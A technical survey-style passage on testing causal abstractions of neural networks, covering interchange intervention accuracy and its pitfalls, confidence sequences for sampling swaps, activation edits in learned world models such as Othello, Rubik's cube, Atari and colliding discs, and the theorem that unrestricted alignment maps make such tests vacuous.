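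Different hypotheses call for different swaps, and some swaps are harder than others, which makes scores hard to compare across hypotheses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests four hypotheses on the same input pairs. The best one reached an average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.891, and the others ranged from 0.777 to 0.808. Two control experiments on the learned alignment scored near chance.

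An IIA score is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the accuracy of random guessing is sometimes too low a baseline. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which answered only half the questions correctly. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS had more random structure to search.

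Swaps that shouldn't change the output can also inflate the score. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues called a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the high-level model's output, and they required at least one such pair in every set of examples they reported.

### Thirty-six swaps on the ring

In the ring and lamp example, the base and source can each start in any of six states, so we can try all 36 ordered pairs. Before the first action, we swap in the source's position p, which gives the high-level model the source's cell and the base's lamp.

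Suppose someone proposes unit c of the five-unit network as the site for p. Unit c affects no other unit, so the swap has no effect and the network continues from the base's cell.

- **Reading the lamp at once.** The swap leaves the lamp alone in both models, so they agree for all 36 pairs.
- **Reading it after "toggle".** The high-level lamp flips if the source's cell is 0, but the network's lamp flips if the base's cell is 0. They agree if both cells are 0 or neither is, which holds for 5 of the 9 combinations of cells. Each combination occurs with four combinations of lamps, so the score is 20/36.
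- **Reading it after three separate runs.** We restart from the swapped state each time and try "toggle", "move, toggle" and "move, move, toggle". These check whether the robot began in cell 0, cell 2 or cell 1. All three readings agree only if base and source have the same cell, so the score is 12/36. In these 12 pairs the swap should change nothing anyway.

The table also includes two swaps of the correct site, the three position units. One swap is in the working network and the other is in the damaged network, whose robot gets stuck in cell 2.

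| Lamp reading | Unit c, working network | Position units, working network | Position units, damaged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 36/36 | 36/36 | 36/36 |
| After "toggle" | 20/36 | 36/36 | 36/36 |
| After "move, toggle" | 20/36 | 36/36 | 24/36 |
| After "move, move, toggle" | 20/36 | 36/36 | 24/36 |
| All three runs correct | 12/36 | 36/36 | 12/36 |

Reading the lamp after "toggle" detects the useless site but not the broken "move", even when the test is restricted to impactful pairs. Unit c fails all 16 of these pairs, while the damaged network passes them all. The toggle test shows that the network uses the position it currently holds, but not how it updates that position.

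Researchers often restrict swaps to inputs that the network already handles correctly, to distinguish a wrong hypothesis from an ordinary mistake by the network. In a test of dynamics, this can remove the evidence that the network gets them wrong. For example, the damaged network fails "move, toggle" from two states. If we drop those states, 16 pairs remain, and the network passes them all.

A test of dynamics needs rollouts after the swap, in which the model runs for several steps without correction. A long rollout isn't enough by itself, because even a thousand moves won't change the lamp. The actions must require the network to update the swapped variable before that variable affects something we can observe.

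Some experiments already count a swap as successful only if every later output is right. Grant and colleagues studied recurrent networks that see a series of tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. If a swap during the response changes the remaining count from 3 to 7, the network must produce seven more tokens and then stop. In one network, two units closely followed the count, but swapping them gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 0.399.

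In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) likewise edit a network's state once and compare its next 12 uncorrected steps with a simulator's.

The site of the intervention matters more in a transformer than in a recurrent network, whose single state carries all the information from one step to the next. Grant and colleagues found that small transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so such a network can still count correctly after we replace only its latest activations.

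### How many swaps are enough

Most networks have far too many pairs to try them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a sample. If they fix the number of swaps n in advance and draw them independently, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees a margin of error ε with probability 1 − δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 swaps. But researchers often watch the score as it comes in, stop when it looks settled, or search for more failures after finding one, and the confidence guarantee doesn't cover these practices.

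Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the true IIA for the chosen distribution of inputs and swaps. Since all the intervals hold at once with this probability, the researcher may look after every swap and stop at any time.

One way to build the sequence widens the Hoeffding intervals to allow for repeated looks. Another uses betting. For each candidate value m of the true IIA, imagine a gambler who bets against m and whose capital after n swaps is

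K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(B_n − m)).

B_t is 1 if swap t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the gambler chooses the stake λ_t using only earlier results. If m is the true IIA, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20. We can therefore reject every m against which the gambler has reached that multiple and keep the rest as a 95% interval. When nearly all swaps succeed, we can reject low values of m quickly.

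Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions of it that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped every retained unit with probability 0.1. The table gives the number of swaps needed to establish a minimum IIA at 95% confidence:

| Simplified network | Minimum IIA | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units that vary most | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
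| Merges units | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Merges units | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |

Across the experiments, betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than a very cautious method, but this is not a saving over ordinary practice. If someone plans 29 swaps in advance and all succeed, that establishes an IIA of at least 0.90, because a lower true score would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. In the best case, being free to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of swaps needed.

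The method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. They draw some swaps from the original distribution Π and the rest from a distribution they can keep adjusting, so the combined distribution is

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃.

Each result then gets the weight Π(I)/q(I), so the average still estimates the original IIA. The mixture keeps this weight below 1/(1 − α), which prevents a few rare swaps from dominating the estimate.

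Choosing swaps based on past failures brought little benefit in practice. The adaptive method needed a median of 3,800 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 0.90 for a network close to that threshold, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. Asiaee considers the method more useful for finding failures. It needed a median of 118 swaps to show that another network's IIA was below 0.70, compared with 88 for random sampling, although it was faster in three of five matched runs.

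The guarantee requires that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the inputs are independent draws from the stated distribution, and that the researcher chooses how to draw each swap before seeing its result. A researcher who tries many sites and reports the best one must also correct for the search.

It is easy to run many swaps that are not independent. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports that none of 384 swaps in a model that processes images and text produced the predicted answer. The swaps reuse 16 pairs of inputs at eight sets of layers and three positions, and the paper warns against counting them as 384 independent problems.

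The result also holds only for the stated distribution of swaps. The simplified network that kept the most variable units had an estimated IIA of 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 0.689 when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee stresses that the method estimates a score reliably but can't show that the score measures the right thing. On the ring, swapping unit c and reading the lamp immediately succeeds every time. The betting method would therefore certify an IIA of at least 0.90 after 64 swaps, the same number it needed when comparing the digit network with an exact copy of itself.

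## Experiments that edit a network's internal state of the environment

An edit tests a network's dynamics only if the network takes a step afterwards. Researchers change the network's state h into a new state h*, which should correspond to an environment state s* of their choice. They then let the network run and compare the result with what the environment does from s*. For one step, the two routes agree if

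τ(g(h*, a)) = f(s*, a).

Most published experiments on learned environment models stop before that step. They check whether the network's output fits s* immediately after the edit, which can miss errors in the transition map, as the lamp readings on the ring did. Most also don't use interchange interventions. Instead, they take a direction from a probe and add a multiple of it to the activations. Because the researcher chooses the multiple, the edited activations may be unlike any the network produces itself. The direction may also change the output without being the one the network normally uses.

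### Editing a board

This line of work began with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. The transformer never received a picture of the board, but probes could decode the board from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, its predicted next moves changed to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that they edited the activations of the latest token (one item of the input sequence, here a move) at several layers. Editing a single layer also worked, but less often.

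Neel Nanda and colleagues simplified the method in 2023. They found that a linear probe is enough to read the board if it labels each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. Each label then has its own direction in the activations, and adding that direction edits the network's representation of the square.

These experiments measure the network's prediction for the next move. A list of legal moves gives far more information about the board than a lamp reading does about the ring, so the results are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. But the network isn't given any more moves after the edit, so the experiments don't test whether it would update the edited board correctly.

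In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar transformers on several Othello-like games. Each game has a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a transition map f, which determines how a move changes the board. NoMidFlip keeps the usual rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and players may move next to any of their own discs. Some networks learned one game from 20 million move sequences, and others learned two games from 40 million.

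To turn over or remove a disc, Chawla and colleagues added five times the probe direction at all eight layers at once. They counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. In networks that had learned two games, directions from a probe for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well on the other game's boards as directions from that game's own probe. This held even for DelFlank, where the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1).

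The network therefore seems to store both games' boards in a shared form and to use them when it predicts moves. However, the two games change the board differently after a move, so an edit that works almost equally well in both games doesn't show which change the network would make next.

Another set of edits comes closer to changing the transition map, because it changes which game's rules the network applies. Many openings are possible in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. On these openings, Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Before the edit, the ordinary Othello moves received 48% of that probability. Pushing a small group of components towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same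 kind of push on a neighbouring component had no effect.

If such an edit switched the update rule, it should also change the board the network computes. A simpler push at layer 5 shifted the network's predictions towards NoMidFlip moves but hardly changed how well a probe could decode the NoMidFlip board afterwards. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network keeps information about both boards and changes how much weight each one gets. With DelFlank, a push at layer 2 did change the computed board, though far from completely, raising the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 from 67% to 77%.

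They also tested a map of whole network states. A fourth game, Iago, has the same rules as ordinary Othello, but each square has a different name in the input. A single rotation of the 512 activations, the same for every layer, mapped the network's states for ordinary Othello to its states for Iago. When they applied the rotation at any layer except the last, the network then predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly. This is a commuting square with layers in place of time steps, because rotating the activations and then running the remaining layers gives nearly the same result as renaming the moves at the start. However, the square relates two ways of running the same network rather than relating the network to the board.

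### Editing a cube and an Atari screen

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) replaced a transformer's representation of the whole state of a Rubik's cube, rather than of one square of a board. Their transformers receive the colours of a scrambled cube and predict the moves that solve it. The input never includes the colours after each move, so the network has to track them itself.

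For each edit, they chose a second cube that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the first. They removed the probe directions for the first cube's colours, added those for the second cube's, and restored the activations to their original length. On the 2×2×2 cube they made 36,440 edits, in layers 5 to 7 of an eight-layer network. On the 3×3×3 cube they edited layers 9 to 15 of 16. An edit succeeded if the network's top prediction was now a good move for the second cube.

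Edits succeeded more often in networks that had also learned to predict the cube's colours after each move than in networks trained only on solutions. The scores use the edit strength with the highest average success, so they are somewhat favourable. As in the Othello experiments, they cover only a single prediction. A stricter test would let the network continue and check whether its moves solve the second cube.

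Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple map from activations to states. They call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same state off the input, and "emergent" only if no such function could read it off the output. Networks trained to output the cube's colours at every step had to represent them, so only the networks trained on solutions alone could have an emergent world model.

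In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined two networks trained to simulate Atari games. IRIS divides each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, which turns noise into an image step by step. In Breakout, where a paddle keeps a ball in play, linear probes on IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.999 and the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85.

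Zhang then shifted the activations at layer 5 of IRIS along the probe directions and measured how much its predictions for the next tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97 for both the paddle and the ball. At the largest shift, the change was about 16 times as large for the paddle as for the ball. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses these representations and relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's.

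That conclusion is too strong, because the measure records how much the predictions change, not whether the predicted ball or paddle moves to the right place. Larger shifts in almost any direction that affects the output would also change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A linear probe on the raw pixels also recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.999, so by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criterion the network didn't learn that part of its world model. The ball's position is a better case, since a linear probe on the pixels failed completely to recover it. Zhang reports no edits of this kind for DIAMOND.

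### Two colliding discs

Liu and Chen come closest to a direct test of the commuting square. Their environment simulates two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. Its state consists of each disc's two coordinates and two velocity components, eight numbers in all. There are no actions, so f depends only on the state.

A recurrent network with a state of 192 numbers receives noisy positions and velocities at time steps 0 to 4 and again at step 7. It then predicts the next 12 steps without any further observations. At step 7, Liu and Chen change one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, in either direction. They make the corresponding edit to the network as follows:

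1. Run the network twice with the same history, once with the real observation at step 7 and once with an observation that contains the new velocity. Subtract the first state from the second.
2. Collect 1,024 such differences and find the few directions that account for most of them. These directions form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Fit a linear formula with a constant term that takes the real state of the discs and the requested change, and returns a list c of distances to move along each direction.
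4. For a new case, compute c from the formula and set h* = h + Uc. Then let the network run for 12 steps.

Liu and Chen calculate the new values from the formula rather than copying them from another run at test time, so this isn't an interchange intervention. It also isn't a probe-direction edit, because the directions come from differences between states that the network produced.

The network has a decoder that turns each of its states into the eight numbers for the discs, and this decoder serves as τ. The simulator supplies f. For every k from 0 to 12, the experiment compares

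τ(gᵏ(h*)) with fᵏ(s*),

where gᵏ and fᵏ stand for k steps of the network and the simulator. It therefore tests the square over a rollout, and it compares the full state at every step instead of a single output such as the next move.

### How strict the test is

A case passes if it meets five limits, which cover the edited velocity, the values the edit should not change, quantities such as the distance between the discs, the average error over the 12 steps, and physical plausibility. The average error must stay below 0.29 times a coordinate's typical spread if nothing collides or bounces, and below 0.55 times that spread otherwise.

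One of the plausibility checks is the one-step square, which steps the decoded state with the simulator and compares the result with the network's next decoded state. The same limit applies to this check and to others measured in much finer units. When there are no collisions or bounces, the limit allows an error of about 20 times a coordinate's typical spread, which is more than the width of the arena. The evidence for the square therefore comes from the 12-step comparison.

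The limit on the edited velocity is generous too. Without collisions or bounces, it allows an error of at least 0.139, which is larger than two of the three sizes of edit. A network that nobody had edited could often meet it, so the result depends heavily on the controls:

- no edit at all
- a random change to the state, of the same size as the real edit
- an edit meant for the other disc
- an edit applied at the wrong time

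All of these behaved as required. With random changes, none of the three networks in the final test passed.

A failed edit might only mean that the network predicts badly, so Liu and Chen also checked that the network could predict the new future when it received the changed velocity as an ordinary observation. In the final test, every network passed this check in at least 92% of cases.

### Four directions and three new networks

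Liu and Chen first tried edits with between 1 and 32 directions on three networks. Four was the smallest number with which at least two of the networks passed. They then fixed the whole procedure and trained three new networks from different random starting points, fitting new directions and a new formula for each. A network passed if at least 80% of its 256 test cases succeeded both with and without collisions or bounces:

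| New network | Without collision or bounce | With collision or bounce | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | yes |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | yes |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | no |

The rule required at least two of the three new networks to pass. Setting it in advance prevents researchers from adjusting the standard to fit the results, but the rule is lenient, since it would be met half the time if each network had an even chance of passing. The percentages are more informative, and they show that the edits work in most cases, including cases where the discs later collide. The third network fell short in the cases without collisions or bounces, which one might expect to be easier.

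The directions and formula fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three networks.

Liu and Chen also changed both velocity components of a disc at once, using directions and a formula fitted only on changes to one component at a time. In networks trained on single changes, a median of 90% of these edits succeeded, compared with 97% when the network received the new velocities as an observation. In networks that had also seen double changes in training, the figures were 98% and 99%. Edits with the wrong direction of motion, or for the wrong disc, did worse.

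The formula adds the two single edits by construction, so the important finding is that the network continues correctly from the sum. When the network observed a double change, its state didn't change by the sum of its responses to the two single changes. The edits that worked best also weren't the closest to the network's own response. An edited state can therefore lead to a good prediction without matching the state the network would have reached by itself.

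### The edit that failed

Edits to position did not pass Liu and Chen's tests. The edits moved one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 along one axis and left the velocities unchanged. At all three distances, the edited networks predicted the new future well enough to meet the basic limits, but so did networks with no edit or a random change. The edits also failed the requirement that an edit for the wrong disc should do worse.

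The shifts were probably too small for the limits. Even the largest is about a third of a coordinate's typical spread, which is less than the error that the velocity tests allow in the edited value. Liu and Chen point out that the network may still represent position and that other edits might succeed. The failure shows that the successful rollouts would have been misleading without controls.

### Why four directions are not a four-dimensional state

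Liu and Chen argue that the network's four velocity directions, one for each component of the discs' velocities, do not form a closed four-dimensional state. Such a state would determine its own next value without input from the rest of the network. They fitted a linear approximation of one time step and measured how much of a change along the four directions stays within them. Only 1.6% did in networks trained on single changes, and just under 3% in those trained on double changes as well. The rest moved to other parts of the state.

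The network's design helps explain this. An observation at step 7 can immediately change only 32 of the 192 numbers, 16 for each disc, while the others depend only on earlier steps. The four directions come from differences between two observations, so they lie within those 32 numbers. The edit therefore changes the same numbers an observation would, and the next step spreads the effect to the rest.

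A map τ that read only these four directions would miss most of the edit's effect one step later, so it couldn't make the square commute. The decoder can still follow the new velocity because it reads all 192 numbers. Liu and Chen also don't assign physical meanings to the individual directions, because rotating the four among themselves and adjusting c to match produces exactly the same edit.

The design also limits what the experiment shows about the network. A perfect edit would recreate the state that the network reaches when it observes the new velocity, so the rollout would only test the network's ordinary predictions. The networks were trained for this, since half of the training weight was on cases with a sudden change of velocity. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, the model of the discs at step 7 is neither learned nor emergent, because the state appears in both the input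 and the output. But their definition leaves out how states change, which matters in the later steps. The network receives no observations during those 12 steps, so its own transition map has to carry the edited velocity forward.

### Swapping a count

Grant and colleagues used interchange interventions followed by a rollout on networks that count tokens and then produce the same number of responses. In the high-level model that fits best, the state consists of a count and a phase. The count goes up by one with each token shown and down by one with each response, and the phase is whether tokens are being shown or responses are being produced.

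The experiments used DAS to find directions for the count, then swapped the count at random time steps. Every later response had to be correct, so each swap tested the transition map repeatedly. In recurrent networks whose input used different tokens for the objects and the responses, a model with a single count fitted better than one with a separate count for each phase.

When the objects and the responses used the same token, however, both models scored low under a rotation. After inspecting the activations, Grant and colleagues designed a third model, but it reached only 58.1%. When they allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, scores for one type of recurrent network rose above 95%. This happened with both the one-count model and the two-count model, so a high score no longer distinguished between them.

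### What counts as the state of a transformer

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no single state through which all information must pass. At every layer, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token. When it processes a later token, it can use all of these to find and retrieve information.

This makes it hard to edit a transformer's state. Suppose a transformer has read a list of actions on the ring, and we change the robot's position in the activations of the latest token at layer 5. The stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens stay the same, and so do those of the latest token in the lower layers. When the network reads the next action, it may work out the old position again from these. There are several ways to define the state, and each leaves something different untouched:

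| What we call the state | What an edit leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| The latest token at one layer | All earlier tokens, and the latest token in lower layers |
| The latest token at several layers | All earlier tokens, and the latest token at the other layers |
| All tokens at one layer | Stored keys and values in lower layers |
| The stored keys and values of all tokens | Nothing, but this state grows with every token |

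The original Othello experiment edited the latest token at several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition calls for editing all tokens at one layer, because everything the network later computes for those tokens has to pass through that layer. They argue that the two approaches are compatible because a transformer may build and use its world model across several layers. One layer can then be enough to read the state, even if changing it reliably requires editing more than one.

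This reconciles the definition with experiments on the current prediction, but not with rollouts, because each new token starts at the bottom of the network, where it can read the unedited keys and values of earlier tokens. Only the full set of stored keys and values is a state in the strict sense, since together with the next token it determines everything that follows. But like a stored list of past actions, this set satisfies the square too easily.

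To test whether a smaller state is enough, Grant and colleagues replace all the activations of the latest token at one layer with those from another run. If the network then continues like the other run, those activations contain everything relevant about the past and can be treated as the state. If it continues as before, it is relying on earlier tokens. In their two-layer transformers, only the first layer needs testing, because the second layer's output can't pass information to other tokens. They also prove that transformers with too few layers can't carry a state forward this way.

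### A step may be a token or a layer

The choice of time step is just as important. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether a transformer computes the environment's state after each token from its state after the previous one. They trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. The models had to give the current order after each one.

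To see how information travels through the network, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the network on the result. Then they restored the original activations at one layer, for all tokens up to a chosen point, and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of tokens they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, whereas it would have grown steadily if the network worked through the sequence one step at a time.

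This pattern fits a method that combines neighbouring actions in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. For eight moves on the ring, the layers would compute:

- Layer 1: two moves make "+2".
- Layer 2: two such pairs make "+4", which is the same as "+1" on a ring of three cells.
- Layer 3: two such groups make "+8", which is the same as "+2".

A robot that starts in cell 0 is therefore in cell 2. The network doesn't need the robot's position after seven moves to compute its position after eight. Along the way, the network stores the effects of groups of actions rather than successive states of the environment.

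Some of the networks also used a shortcut, first computing whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps and then finding the rest by combining groups. Both kinds of network were accurate on sequences up to roughly the length of those in training, and much less accurate on longer ones. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They caution that networks using these methods would show the observed patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the networks use them.

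In such a network, a probe on the last layer may recover the correct state after every token, so the square commutes from token to token in ordinary runs. But editing that state wouldn't affect the next token's answer, because the network doesn't compute that answer from it. Treating layers as time steps doesn't help either, because each layer doubles the number of actions covered instead of adding one. Other transformers do carry a state forward. The network that learned taxi routes from random walks lost track of its position when Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from earlier steps. Researchers therefore have to establish the right choice of state and step separately for each network.

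When a network writes out its intermediate results, it is easier to choose what counts as the state and what counts as one step. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, the transformer outputs the current state after each action and then reads it as part of its next input. The state is therefore a visible token, and one step is the production of the next state token. Swapping activations between prompts showed that nearly the same components produced the new state at every step, mainly one early component at the current action and several late ones at the latest token. This is what one would expect if the network applied the same transition map at each step.

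Even then, the network may not store a variable in one place where a swap can change it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies the carry in four-digit arithmetic, which passes from one column to the next much as a state passes from one time step to the next. The experiment used Boundless DAS to search four layers, at two positions in the text, for a set of directions that holds the carry. The swaps were meant to change only one digit of the answer.

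On 64 new pairs of problems, the best swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. These low scores are evidence against the idea that the model stores the carry at one of these sites in a form that a rotation can isolate. They don't rule out a carry, because the model could spread it over several layers or recompute it from the digits in the prompt, and a swap at a single site would fail in either case.

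## Why an unrestricted alignment map makes the test empty

When swaps fail under a rotation, a researcher can try a more flexible alignment map φ. The definitions allow this because every invertible change of coordinates gives an exact transformation. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel, proves under five assumptions that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network that solves the same task.

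The theorem concerns input-restricted distributed abstraction. "Distributed" means that φ first changes the coordinates within each layer and then assigns each high-level variable its own coordinates. "Input-restricted" means that interventions insert only values that the network produces on some input, possibly after earlier swaps. Interchange interventions test exactly this kind of abstraction, so under the theorem's assumptions every algorithm has some φ that gives it an IIA of 100%.

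### How a map can supply the answers

A small example network receives a state (p, l) of the ring with the lamp and has to output the lamp's state after "toggle". Its hidden layer has two units. Unit a holds the number of the input state, from 1 to 6, and unit b holds the answer, which the network looks up in a table. The network outputs "on" if b is above 0.5, and a has no effect on the output.

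Suppose someone claims that the hidden layer stores the robot's position separately, and that the network then works out the answer from the position and the lamp. To make this claim pass, we choose a φ that writes the state's number into both coordinates:

| State (p, l) | Hidden layer (a, b) | After φ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
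| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 5) |
| (2, 1) | (6, 1) | (6, 6) |

We use the first new coordinate as the site for the position. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (4, 2), a pair that no input produces, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The swap should put the robot in cell 0 with the lamp off, and a toggle should then turn the lamp on. We therefore let φ⁻¹ map (4, 2) to a = 42 and b = 1, and the network outputs "on".

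There are 30 such pairs of different numbers. For each one, we set a to ten times the source's number plus the base's number, which keeps φ invertible, and set b to the correct answer for the ring. In the other six pairs, base and source are the same, so the swap leaves the network's own answer, which is right. All 36 swaps succeed, although the network never uses a separate position and 30 of the answers come from φ.

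### The five assumptions

The general theorem uses the same trick, and its assumptions ensure that there is always room for it:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but lists of arbitrary real numbers do not.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
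3. Every answer is within reach from every layer. For each possible answer, some activations make the rest of the network rank it first without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. It has a separate unit for each variable of the algorithm, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

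The second assumption matters most, because φ has to identify the input from the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, both before and after training. This holds even though many operations inside a transformer can map different vectors to the same result.

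For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a very smooth function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a finite number of training steps doesn't move the weights into the thin set. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. Collisions are still possible if, for example, someone gives two words exactly the same embedding or rounds the numbers coarsely.

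For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof also requires later layers to keep the activations created by earlier swaps distinct. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are one-to-one on the vectors that real inputs produce, but not on arbitrary vectors.

The theorem also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token prompts. A single 32-bit activation therefore can't hold a different number for every prompt, and we need experiments to find out whether the problem arises in practice.

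### The proof in steps

The proof builds φ one layer at a time:

1. Reserve one coordinate in the network for each variable of the algorithm, and leave the others spare.
2. Take all the activation vectors that can occur in this layer before anyone intervenes there. There are only countably many. Let φ write a number that identifies the whole vector into every coordinate.
3. To read a variable, look at its coordinate. The number identifies the activations, and these identify the input and any earlier swaps. τ can then run the algorithm itself and report the variable's value.
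4. A swap between different runs puts numbers that don't belong together side by side. No ordinary run produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activations that lead to the required answer. By the third assumption such activations exist, and because the network is continuous, so does a whole region around them. The region contains uncountably many points, so every swap can have its own.
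5. The spare coordinates keep a record of all earlier variables, so the same construction works in the next layer.

In step 3, τ performs the algorithm's computation, much as it replayed the past actions for the network that stored its whole history. In step 4, φ writes the result back into the network.

### What the maps achieve in practice

The proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using three kinds of φ. The simplest leaves the units as they are, and the search is for the best ones to swap. The second is linear, a rotation that may include a reflection. The third is a reversible network, whose input can be computed from its output. Its number of layers and their width determine how complicated φ can be.

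The first experiment used the earlier task about two pairs of objects and a network with three layers of 16 units. Under linear maps, the algorithm that computes an equality for each pair scored much lower in the third layer than in the first. With a ten-layer reversible network as φ, the algorithm scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. In networks with random weights, the most complicated maps reached an IIA of over 80%. As training went on, simpler maps also scored high.

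A second task gives a clearer test, because the researchers built the right answer into the network. The network has to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C are each true if two objects are equal. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" first. Another computes "A or C" first and then combines it with B. The two algorithms always give the same output but have different intermediate variables.

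Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm scored perfectly and the second scored about 0.75. When they trained a network on the second algorithm, the first scored about 0.65 with linear maps. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored perfectly or almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm the researchers had trained into each network.

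The next experiments tested language models on a task called indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout their training.

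Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But all four models reached an IIA of 100% with random weights, before any training, when φ was a reversible network. After full training, the two smaller models scored lower than they had with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of these trained models had become too similar for φ to separate easily.

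The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. How complicated φ had to be depended on the stage of training:

| Alignment map | When IIA was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | At every stage, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
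| Linear | Only approximately, in the fully trained model |

These results held for most of five further training runs of the same model. In one run the model never learned the task, and in another it learned the task but the researchers found no good φ.

The random models don't solve the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, but the proof suggests why their scores can still be perfect. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, so φ can't correct the network's answer. After a swap between different runs, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that lead to the required answer, however bad the network's ordinary answers are. IIA counts only runs with a swap, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network can do the task, and researchers need to report its ordinary accuracy as well.

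### An algorithm that stayed at chance

For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a suitable φ exists if the assumptions hold. This algorithm solves the task with two pairs of objects by copying the first object into a variable and computing everything else in one step.

Sutter and colleagues first measured how well φ fitted its own training examples. It never got above 55% when trained on 1.28 million swaps, but exceeded 99% when trained on 1,000. The reversible network could therefore memorise a thousand answers, but apparently lacked the capacity for the full function. They then checked whether the network under study had lost information about its inputs. No two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations, and this was also true in nine more samples.

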